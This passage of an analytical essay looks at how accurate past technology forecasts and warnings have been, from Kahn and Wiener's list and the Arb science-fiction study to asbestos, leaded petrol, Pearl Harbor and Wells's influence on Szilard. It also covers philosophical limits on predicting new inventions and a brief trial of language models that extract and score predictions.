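In 1967, the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts graded the list. The five grades were "bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "okay" (a good prediction that had come true), "not yet", "oops" and "what?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average grade was "okay" or better.

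About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The experts gave the highest grades to cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, television broadcast directly from satellites to homes, and many uses of lasers. They gave the lowest grades to human hibernation and to digging and mining with nuclear explosions. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

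Luke Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for Open Philanthropy, was more troubled by how sure Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concluded that this probably meant they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen. They had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations on which they would accept even odds, give or take a factor of five. Those odds imply probabilities of up to 83 per cent, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the main 100 were even more likely.

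The Brier score can measure how inaccurate such confident forecasts were. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a probability of 92.5 per cent and 45 of them occurred, their score was about 0.47, which is worse than if they had given each one 50 per cent.

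Karnofsky instead thinks that people often get 40 to 50 per cent of their interesting predictions right and look foolish only because they present them as near certainties. Kahn and Wiener's list fits that description fairly well. Someone who read it in 1967 as a list of things with an even chance of happening would have learned a good deal about the year 2000.

### Why one study finds 76 per cent and another 37

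Karnofsky also mentions two studies that found overall accuracies of 76 and 37 per cent. He does not name them in his text, but the 76 per cent is almost certainly from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), and the 37 per cent is probably from Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues' *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). The two studies counted such different things that the gap between their figures is little evidence of which forecasters were better.

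Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about land warfare in or around 2020 from five works of the 1990s and asked ten senior scientists employed by the US Army to grade them. They left out statements too vague to assess, and where an author had written that a technology might become available, they removed the "might". They allowed partial credit and counted a forecast as entirely true if any technically advanced country had a tested prototype by 2020, even if no army used it. One of the five works was an adventure novel by Ralph Peters, an intelligence officer in the US Army, so this is a rare case of researchers grading a story alongside other forecasts. Kott and Perconti were struck by the novel's accuracy on some technologies and suggested that it came from Peters's job.

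Fye and colleagues allowed the event to come early or late by at most 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. If somebody in 1995 had forecast an unmanned scout vehicle for 2020, and one was working by 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the vehicle came fifteen years early and the margin was seven and a half. According to Kott and Perconti, only 14 per cent of the forecasts in the 2013 study that looked more than ten years ahead met its standard, compared with 38 or 39 per cent of the shorter ones.

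A generous margin of error can also make a wrong forecast count as correct. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it passed 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong as written, but it was only about five years out, and a margin of 30 per cent of the 28-year forecast period would allow about eight.

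That forecast is at least precise enough to check. Another from his collection, made in 1964, was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from past exercises how far to trust long-range forecasts, but decided that he could learn little from them. Most of the forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities, and few could be compared with what a simple method, such as extending a trend, would have predicted. Often nobody had planned to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard. He commissioned Mullins to examine at least 400 more for *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), but found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

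### Inventions, dates and effects

The records are more consistent about which kinds of prediction succeed. In an earlier post, *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression was that futurists had judged technical feasibility far more accurately than the educated elite of their day, as long as their predictions did not violate known physics. But he thought they often expected advances sooner than they came, and showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which working inventions people would want to buy. He stressed that he had not made a systematic survey.

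The Arb study supports him on social effects. Together, the three writers were right in 110 of 216 predictions about what technology could do (51 per cent) and 61 of 173 about how it would affect the economy or culture (35 per cent). All three did worse on the second kind, with Asimov right in 73 per cent of the first and 32 per cent of the second. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) had found the same pattern in an earlier generation of American predictions. Fewer than half of these had come true or were on the way to doing so, and those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself.

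Part of the reason is that effects depend on what people choose to do. Scientific American notes that Asimov expected large solar power stations in the desert and a worldwide campaign for birth control. It attributes such misses to a lack of will rather than technology. *What we got wrong*, a European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) review of failed predictions, gives the example of Google Glass, internet-connected spectacles that worked but did not sell. Text messages began as a minor extra but were an instant success.

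The evidence on dates is less consistent. Scientific American concludes from Asimov's record that almost every technology arrives later than science fiction writers imagine, but Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. Perhaps popular writers are more optimistic than technical forecasters. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as fitting a curve to past data, worked best for predicting when.

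### Warnings of harm

None of these studies reports a separate score for warnings. They mostly count inventions, and a warning about an invention usually involves two claims, that the technology will exist and that it will do harm. The records give some reason to trust thoughtful people on the first claim and less reason to trust them on the second. Someone who is bad at foreseeing social effects can miss a danger as easily as imagine one, so this does not mean that warnings exaggerate.

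A warning that people heed also lowers its author's score. EUISS counts acid rain, ozone depletion and the year 2000 problem among the harms that people averted by acting on a prediction. A scorer who only checked whether the harm occurred would give all three predictions a 0.

Forecasters of disaster cannot always claim that their warnings prevented it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes governments began. As the deadline approached, he changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s". The predicted famines did not happen, and he could not credit his warning because he had said that no action could prevent them. EUISS argues that he assumed recent trends would continue and left out people's ability to adapt to scarcity. Luu looked briefly at well-known pessimists and thought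 they had been no more accurate than the optimists.

A prediction of human extinction can never be scored as correct, because nobody would be left to score it. Heinlein predicted that humanity would not become extinct, and anyone alive to check that prediction would find it correct. In a record compiled by survivors, every prediction of extinction will therefore have failed, however high the risk was.

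A low hit rate is not a good reason to ignore a warning. In the drawbridge experiment, an operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood was above 10 per cent, so a series of warnings could be worth acting on even if five in six were wrong. Warnings are better judged by whether harm follows about as often as predicted, but the writers in these studies hardly ever gave a probability.

In *Long range subjective probability* (2016), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues examined predictions closer to warnings, namely experts' judgements in 1988 and 1997 of risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for predictions further ahead on topics where specialists had no initial advantage. Wise had found that expert knowledge made little or no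 difference to predictions about technology. Luu thought deep knowledge of a subject was what the best predictors had in common, but had picked those predictors from memory, partly because they had done well. Expertise probably helps with some dangers and not others, so an expert's warning deserves more weight if specialists have done well on similar questions before.

### Scoring by machine

Full records could show how often people who give warnings turn out to be right, but compiling them is slow. The Arb study took about eight weeks of one person's time, five of them spent collecting texts. In 2025 Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, tried using language models for the other two steps, finding the predictions and scoring them. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes a trial on one newspaper article by Asimov.

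Arb's readers had found 14 predictions in the article, and OpenAI's model o1 found 15. Ten predictions were on both lists. On a scale from 0 to 2, the model gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. Spicer had found that the model's scores were generally harsher than Arb's and had adjusted his instructions to bring them closer, so the agreement is not independent evidence that either set of scores is right.

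The models were inconsistent at finding the predictions. In repeated attempts on the same article, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17, and o1 found between 12 and 17. Newer models may well be more consistent, but someone would still have to decide whether a near miss counts, which is much of what Karnofsky and Luu disagreed about. Asimov's article also stated its predictions fairly openly, and Spicer does not know whether the method would work on texts that only imply them, as novels usually do.

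## Why some warnings are ignored and others are heeded

Hit rates measure how often predictions came true, but not whether anyone acted on them in time. To test the claim that people recognise accurate warnings only in hindsight, we have to look at warnings they heeded as well as ones they missed.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and took it by surprise, although American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, argued that officials had received signals of the attack, but along with a much larger amount of irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. Some people instead blamed negligent officers, and others suspected a plot by President Roosevelt.

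Several of the signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor look obvious today. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning a surprise attack there, but naval intelligence did not believe it. In September Japan asked its consul in Honolulu to report where in the harbour the warships lay. That looks like preparation for a bombing raid, but Japan was also asking about ships in other ports. On 27 November Washington sent its commanders a "war warning" that named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that soldiers could guard them, which made them easy to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw a large formation of aircraft approaching. The officer they telephoned assumed it was American bombers due from California.

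Each signal before the attack on Pearl Harbor had a likely innocent explanation, and even a strong signal can leave an attack unlikely. Suppose a signal appears in the week before 80 per cent of attacks and in 8 per cent of all other weeks. This is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but if the chance of an attack on Hawaii in any given week is 1 in 200, the signal raises it only to about 5 per cent. A second signal of the same strength would raise it to 33 per cent if the two were independent. Many of the signals in 1941 were not independent, because a Japanese plan to invade the Philippines would have produced much of the same evidence.

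*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the analyst's problem at Pearl Harbor as a choice between raising the alarm now and waiting to learn more. Raising the alarm also has drawbacks. In June 1940, Washington put the army in Hawaii on full alert for several weeks, and no attack came.

Wohlstetter's account explains why officers did not expect an attack on Hawaii. It explains less convincingly why they did so little after receiving a message labelled a war warning. Spreading out the aircraft would have taken little effort, so it would have been worth doing even if the chance of an air raid was only 5 per cent.

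### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Warnings about technology usually concern slower harms. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, contains fourteen histories of hazards to health and the environment. The Agency asked each contributor to find the first credible scientific warning and report what governments then did.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. She could suggest why, because a medical inspector had seen sharp, glass-like particles in the dust under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said that nine people from his workroom had already died. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories were now taking considerable trouble to control the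 dust. The inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease, and nobody checked the story of the nine deaths.

The evidence that asbestos was dangerous became hard to dismiss in 1930, when government inspectors published a study of 363 workers. Among those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, 66 per cent had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, reports only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The government banned all asbestos in 1998.

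Deane warned that asbestos damaged the lungs, and the first controls came 33 years after her report. She did not know about its worst effect, mesothelioma, a cancer that a few months' exposure can cause and that typically appears about forty years later. Researchers in South Africa published the evidence for that link in 1960, and asbestos was banned 38 years after that. These are separate delays, and treating them as a single hundred-year delay in accepting Deane's warning would credit her with knowledge she did not have. Both are long enough to need explaining.

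One cause was that the diseases developed slowly. Workers who fell ill had breathed the dust of earlier, dirtier decades, so a manager could always reply that conditions had since improved, as Murray did in 1906. Nobody could prove otherwise for another twenty years or more. Factory workers also took the retired colleagues at the annual pensioners' party as proof that the risk was low, but this left out those who had died of the dust, a mistake Deane had pointed out in 1898. Money mattered too, because firms made the profits while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the costs. When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, its directors tried to stop him publishing.

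People took the warnings about leaded petrol seriously at first and then stopped. In 1922 Mansfield Clark, a professor of chemistry, told the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang in the air of busy streets. General Motors wanted to add lead to petrol to stop its engines knocking. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data. In 1924 the additive killed about a dozen of the workers who made it and drove others mad. New York City banned leaded petrol for more than three years, and in 1925 the industry stopped producing it for nine months.

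At a government conference that year, Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). He was right. Production resumed, and the United States began to phase out the fuel only in the 1970s. Lead damages children's brains even at levels that doctors once considered safe.

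The United States removed lead from petrol mainly to protect catalytic converters. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, American car makers had to fit converters to comply with the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the platinum inside them. The Environmental Protection Agency added health grounds partly in case somebody invented a converter without platinum. Many people had already accepted the health warning in 1924, so the date on which a government acts is a poor guide to when people accepted a warning.

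### Cases chosen because they went wrong

The Agency picked its cases from "well-known hazards", all of which governments had once regarded as harmless. Such a collection can show how sound warnings come to be ignored, but not what share of all warnings are sound, because it leaves out every warning that proved wrong. It also can't show what share of sound warnings are ignored, because a danger that people deal with promptly seldom becomes a well-known hazard. The Agency also acknowledges that many of its authors had taken part in the events they described. Greenberg, for example, had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

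Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, chose his cases in a similar way. He explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that he began by noticing how often investigators find, after a disaster, an expert who had foreseen it. He and a co-author then studied such experts, including the accountant who warned about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, and found that people regularly ignored them. A reader replied that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, predict an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few without deserving any credit.

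The Agency also gives some examples of warnings that people heeded. In September 1854 the physician John Snow investigated a cholera outbreak in central London and found that nearly all of the first 83 people who died had drunk from one street pump. He recommended removing its handle, and the authorities did so the next day. Most medical experts believed that cholera spread through the air, and nobody identified the microbe responsible for another thirty years. The outbreak was already declining, so removing the handle probably saved fewer lives than is popularly believed. But if Snow had been wrong, removing it would have done little harm beyond angering some residents.

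The ozone warning of 1974 is a stronger example, because the harm was not yet visible. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons in aerosols in 1977, eight years before anyone reported the hole over Antarctica. According to PreventionWeb, five of the histories in the Agency's second volume (2013) also show the benefits of a quick response. These cases show that some warnings are recognised in time, but nobody has a full list of warnings, so nobody can count how often people miss sound ones.

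### Looking for false alarms

Governments also act on warnings that turn out to be wrong. While preparing its first volume, the Agency asked industry representatives for examples of needless precautions and received none that it thought suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a more thorough search, which used published work and interviews to collect 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm.

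They counted a case as genuine only if a regulator had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. The regulator's action could be a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, for instance. The phrase "high confidence" comes from a scale used by climate scientists, on which it means 67 to 95 per cent.

Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, expecting a crop disease that did not return. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required warning labels on the artificial sweetener saccharin, which it wrongly believed caused cancer in people. American regulators were also slow to let food producers kill germs with radiation, which proved harmless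 to consumers. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the Agency's 2013 volume, explains why Hansen and Tickner rejected the other 84.

| Category | Reason for rejecting the case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of the 88) | Evidence showed a danger | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" (another third) | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
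| Unregulated alarm | No regulator acted | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The activity had other dangers | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | Removing one danger would have created another | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism |

These rules make false alarms hard to find. The scare over the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, began in 1998 with a study of 12 children. Large studies later found no link between the vaccine and autism. The scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm because many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. It did not count under these rules because parents, not regulators, heeded it.

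The rules also put the burden of proof on anyone claiming a false alarm, since a disputed danger did not count as one until scientists were confident that it was absent. If all the disputed cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to more than 30. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the "real" risks were doubtful too. He argued that Hansen and his colleagues had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes, so that even a danger that did not exist could count as real.

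The study shows that critics of regulation had used many weak examples, but it doesn't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings. The false alarms come from a list compiled by people who disliked regulation, and the best-known missed warnings come from a list of disasters, so neither list is a fair sample of the warnings that governments receive.

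### Why a story is easier to ignore

Deane's warning was ignored even though it appeared in the annual report of the Chief Inspector of Factories, which went to politicians and officials with the power to reduce the danger. A story rarely names anyone who ought to act. In 1909, for example, no official was responsible for stopping people from living alone behind screens. Clarke complains that even the American government has no office responsible for detecting new dangers of every kind, so a novelist who noticed one would have no obvious place to report it.

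Readers also discount a warning because it comes in a story. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914), a novel about a war with atomic bombs. He later recalled that it made a great impression on him, but that he regarded it as fiction and did not wonder whether such things could happen. If one of the people best able to judge the idea reacted this way, other readers probably did too.

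Readers are partly right to discount warnings in fiction, because an invented plot is not evidence. But a reader who dismisses the plot may also dismiss the facts and arguments that the author took from experts. Wells, for example, learned about radioactivity from a book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, a leading expert on the subject.

An old setting can make a true statement sound absurd. While working on Arb Research's study of the Big Three science fiction writers, its founder Gavin Leech often smirked at a prediction and then realised that it had come true under a different name. He described an "aura of preposterousness" around the 1950s. He laughed, for example, at Asimov's accurate prediction in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. This is the reverse of hindsight bias, since Leech knew the outcome and the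 prediction still struck him as silly. It is one person's impression, but it suggests that some authors get too little credit after the event, just as others get too much.

### Wells and Szilard

Despite these obstacles, some stories have influenced people before any disaster. In September 1933, when Szilard was a refugee in London, he read that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of industrial power from atoms as "moonshine". This set him thinking, and he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. In 1934 he applied for a patent, which he assigned to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He said later that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

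Szilard recorded that memory after Hiroshima, when hindsight could have shaped it, but a letter from the time partly supports it. In March 1934 he sent a few pages of the novel to Sir Hugo Hirst, head of the General Electric Company, a British manufacturer (Szilard's correspondence with the company, 1934). He joked that it was all moonshine, but added that writers might forecast the industrial uses of the new physics better than scientists. The letter shows that Szilard had Wells in mind nearly five years before anyone announced that uranium atoms could split. But it is about power and does not mention bombs, so it does not confirm that the novel made him keep the patent secret.

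Wells's influence was probably real but narrow. Szilard got the idea of the chain reaction from thinking about neutrons, which had not been discovered when the novel appeared in 1914, and not from Wells. The novel also did little to prevent atomic war. In 1939 Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible, and the American government eventually built them. By 1939 physicists in several countries did not need Wells to point out this possibility, because they had seen it in the splitting of uranium.

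### Two presidents

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes its war simulation for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it shortly after its release and described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later. According to MEL Magazine, the defence experts in the room had to suppress their smirks. Reagan asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether this could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think".

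On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after asking his question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications. This history comes mainly from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, and the Modern War Institute outlines it in a summary of a talk he gave. The sequence of events makes it likely that the film started the review, but the government might have acted without it.

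Specialists already knew about the danger. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had written about the vulnerability of shared military computers in 1967, and the screenwriters consulted him. His warning reached a president about sixteen years later, through the film. Even then, the government acted on only part of the plot. Its directive was about keeping intruders out and didn't address the more frightening idea that a computer might launch the missiles by itself.

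Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a terrorist who attacks New York with an engineered virus. President Clinton read it, and in an interview printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (1999) he called it interesting, "especially when he said what his sources were", because they seemed fairly credible to him. A photograph in the National Library of Medicine's *White House Roundtable on Biological Warfare Preparation* (1998) shows Clinton at a meeting on the subject with scientists and senior officials in April 1998. The novel also helped guide the thinking that led to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency store of medicines and equipment, according to Ali Khan, who once ran the agency in charge of the stockpile and spoke to TIME.

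Preston's novel probably made a president more interested in a policy that already existed. A Japanese sect had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and in 1996 Congress had passed a law to help American cities prepare for chemical and biological attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) therefore overstated the novel's influence when it complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars in an exaggerated response to a work of science fiction.

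A better reason to be wary of this case is that the novel and the experts may not have been fully independent. The biologist Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who had long worried about germ weapons, reportedly advised Preston on the novel and also sat at Clinton's roundtable. That would make the experts' agreement with the novel weaker evidence than it seemed to Clinton, even if Lederberg was right.

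It is hard to say whether the warning was sound. No attack like the one in the novel has happened, although letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. The stockpile has been useful against other dangers, and in 2020 officials ordered 500 million masks for it in response to COVID-19.

### What these stories had in common

All three stories reached someone who could do something about the danger. Szilard had the expertise to see how a chain reaction might work, and the presidents had the power to give orders. Each could also take an easy first step without believing the plot. Szilard could keep a patent secret, Reagan could ask a general a question, and Clinton could call a meeting.

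The writers had also relied on experts, so anyone who checked the story found that it had a factual basis. Reagan's question would have led to no action if Vessey had reported that military computers were safe. The stories drew attention to what the experts already knew. Ware had expertise and a sound argument in 1967, but a president asked about the problem only after seeing a film.

Three successes are too few to prove that these features matter, and they are famous because they had effects. A proper test would also need stories that reached powerful readers and changed nothing, but people have little reason to remember those. Asbestos gives a reason for doubt, because Deane's readers had the authority to act and a practical remedy in better ventilation. A story can also draw attention to a danger that isn't real. Reagan and Clinton would presumably have found an equally gripping but mistaken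 story just as interesting, so their response was sensible because the stories were checked afterwards.

### Was it reasonable to wait?

Some people who look foolish now for ignoring a sound warning had good reasons to doubt it. Szilard's patent, for example, described chain reactions in beryllium and carbon that would not have worked, and it relied partly on particles that nobody had shown to exist. Szilard could not name an element that would sustain a chain reaction. The physicists he approached showed no enthusiasm, and one told him that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. On the evidence of 1934, they were right to doubt that he had found a source of power, let alone a weapon.

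They had less reason to refuse him an experiment. Szilard thought £2,000 would pay for a systematic test of the elements, a small sum to risk on a slim chance of something so important. But their refusal may have been lucky, because if he had discovered fission in 1935, Germany would have had four more years to work on a bomb before the war.

Heeding a warning that proves false can be reasonable too. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected a dozen soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people. Officials believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. Vaccinating the country would cost about $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of that financial loss in a similar pandemic,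 it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7 per cent, even without counting the lives saved.

The decision to make the vaccine therefore looks sound, even though the epidemic never came, but the decision to start vaccinating people is more doubtful. One member of the advisory committee suggested storing the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but others thought that distributing it would then take too long. 40 million people received it, and some died as a result. If the virus had spread, the same officials might now be cited as examples of people who heeded a warning.

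A ban on asbestos in 1906 would have been hard to justify on Deane's report and one patient's story, especially as asbestos protected people from fire. But an official could have checked whether nine people from one workroom had really died, and the inquiry would have learned a good deal from the answer. By 1967 there was much less excuse for discounting the danger. Most experts had accepted in 1964 that asbestos caused mesothelioma, yet the medical journal *The Lancet* still argued that asbestos could save more lives than it could possibly endanger.

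Leaded petrol is the case where ignoring the warnings is hardest to defend. Everyone involved knew that lead was a poison, other additives were available, and the company selling it had admitted that it had no data on lead in the streets. Henderson asked for absolute proof that the public would be in no danger, which no experiment could have provided. But he also asked for an unbiased investigation, and hardly anyone outside the industry carried one out for several decades, although it was possible.

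## What cannot be described before it exists

The physicists who turned Szilard away in 1934 could not have told him to try uranium, because nobody knew until the end of 1938 that its atoms could split. Two philosophers have argued that such gaps in knowledge are unavoidable, however skilled the forecaster, because nobody can describe an idea before somebody has had it. If they are right, some warnings come late because they depend on ideas nobody has had yet, rather than because of bias or neglect.

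### Popper and the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its later stages. Karl Marx, for example, thought that capitalism must give way to socialism. Popper had worked out his main criticisms by 1935, but *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his admission that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he announced that he had refuted it. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) examines the five steps of this refutation, which are roughly as follows.

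1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

Step 1 is hard to dispute, since discoveries such as antibiotics have changed history greatly. But if knowledge strongly influences history without fully determining it, step 3 follows only for the parts that depend on new knowledge. Some parts hardly depend on it. For example, the world cannot have more 60-year-olds in 2050 than it had 36-year-olds in 2026, whatever anyone discovers in between.

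Popper found it convincing in itself that we cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He also offered a proof that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance, because by the time it had finished, the results would no longer lie in the future. His argument is persuasive about the content of a discovery, but people can still predict that somebody will make one. For example, a patient who gives a blood sample on Monday may be sure she will know her blood group by Friday, though she cannot yet say what it is.

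McDonough traces step 2 to Popper's view that the world is more like a cloud, which keeps changing shape, than a clock, which runs regularly. That would make long-range prediction very difficult, but it would not establish Popper's claim that such prediction is impossible for "strictly logical reasons".

Popper immediately limited his conclusion. He accepted that economists, for instance, can predict what will happen under certain conditions. Most warnings have this conditional form. When Molina and Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer if production continued, they did not have to predict what people would discover or decide.

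McDonough gives the example of the English economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known how much farmers would later learn about growing food. His prediction would have been easier to defend if he had said that people would starve unless farmers learned to grow more. Popper's argument applies to optimists too, since anyone who says that nobody will ever find out how to build a dangerous thing is also predicting the growth of knowledge.

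### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined two people talking in the Old Stone Age. One predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. In explaining the rim, the spokes and the hub, the first person invents the wheel himself, so there is no later invention left to predict. The Acton Institute's *Tempering predictions of progress* quotes MacIntyre's general conclusion that nobody can predict an invention that consists essentially in "the elaboration of a radically new concept".

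This argument depends on three premises. A person can't predict an invention without saying what it is. They can't say what it is without working out the concept. And working out the concept is the same as inventing it.

People can describe an invention by what it will do, so a forecaster does not always have to say what it is. A Stone Age forecaster with no idea of a wheel could have said that one person would some day move a load that then took ten people. Nobody could have built anything from that forecast, but it might have been enough for people to prepare for the consequences.

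The wheel doesn't fit well with the premise that working out the concept amounts to inventing the thing. Scientific American's *Why It Took So Long to Invent the Wheel* dates the wheel to about 3500 BC, when people were already casting metal alloys and building canals and sailing boats. They could easily think of a rolling cylinder, but it was much harder to think of a way to attach a platform that stays still, and then to make the parts. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker would have had the idea thousands of years before anyone had a cart.

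MacIntyre could reply that he meant only inventions for which the sole difficulty is coming up with the concept. That would save his argument, but the argument would then apply to few of the forecasts people make. The Acton Institute, writing about Bill Gates's predictions of technical progress, concedes that much of what he described was not radically new in this sense. For dangerous technologies, the time between concept and device can be long enough to be useful. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and the first one ran in Chicago in 1942.

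### What people can still predict

Both arguments rule out detailed descriptions of ideas that nobody has had. They still allow predictions based on physical limits, trends and what the people building a technology want.

A physical limit applies to every device, including those nobody has thought of. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the moon, so anyone who accepted Einstein's 1905 theory could have predicted that a reply from there would take at least 2.6 seconds, without knowing anything about the radios astronauts would use.

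People can also extend a trend without any new ideas, but they have to choose the right curve. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) quotes notes from a workshop on electrodes that let paralysed people spell out words on a screen. The speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. The notes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, it might match natural speech by 2020. But two measurements could not show which curve to use. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, it would have passed ordinary speech, at roughly 750 letters a minute, in about 2013. If it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, it would have reached only 22 letters a minute by 2020.

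Predictions from incentives depend on knowing what people want and what stands in their way. Henderson could make his forecast about leaded petrol without any new chemistry, knowing only that the industry wanted to sell it and that the poisoning would be slow. The early warnings about AI by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro likewise start from a machine's goals rather than its design.

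A person can therefore be right about how a harm would arise but have little idea what the device will look like. In 2004 the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert wrote about nanotechnology, which is engineering on the scale of atoms and molecules. They suggested that someone might tap a person's brain activity without their knowledge and transmit information about it. They thought reading thoughts might be difficult but detecting a state such as anger might be rather easy.

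In 2025, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reported a device that decoded, in real time, words that people only imagined saying. Its three users had severe dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles of speech, and electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. The researchers recognised that such devices might reveal words their users meant to keep private. They showed that a decoder for attempted speech could be trained not to pick up inner speech, and they required users of the inner-speech device to unlock it with a keyword.

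Moor and Weckert were right that brain signals can reveal private information. They did not foresee electrodes that help people speak, whose users were willing participants rather than people whose brains were being secretly tapped. The safeguards also depended on details of the equipment that nobody could have known in 2004.

### The price of waiting

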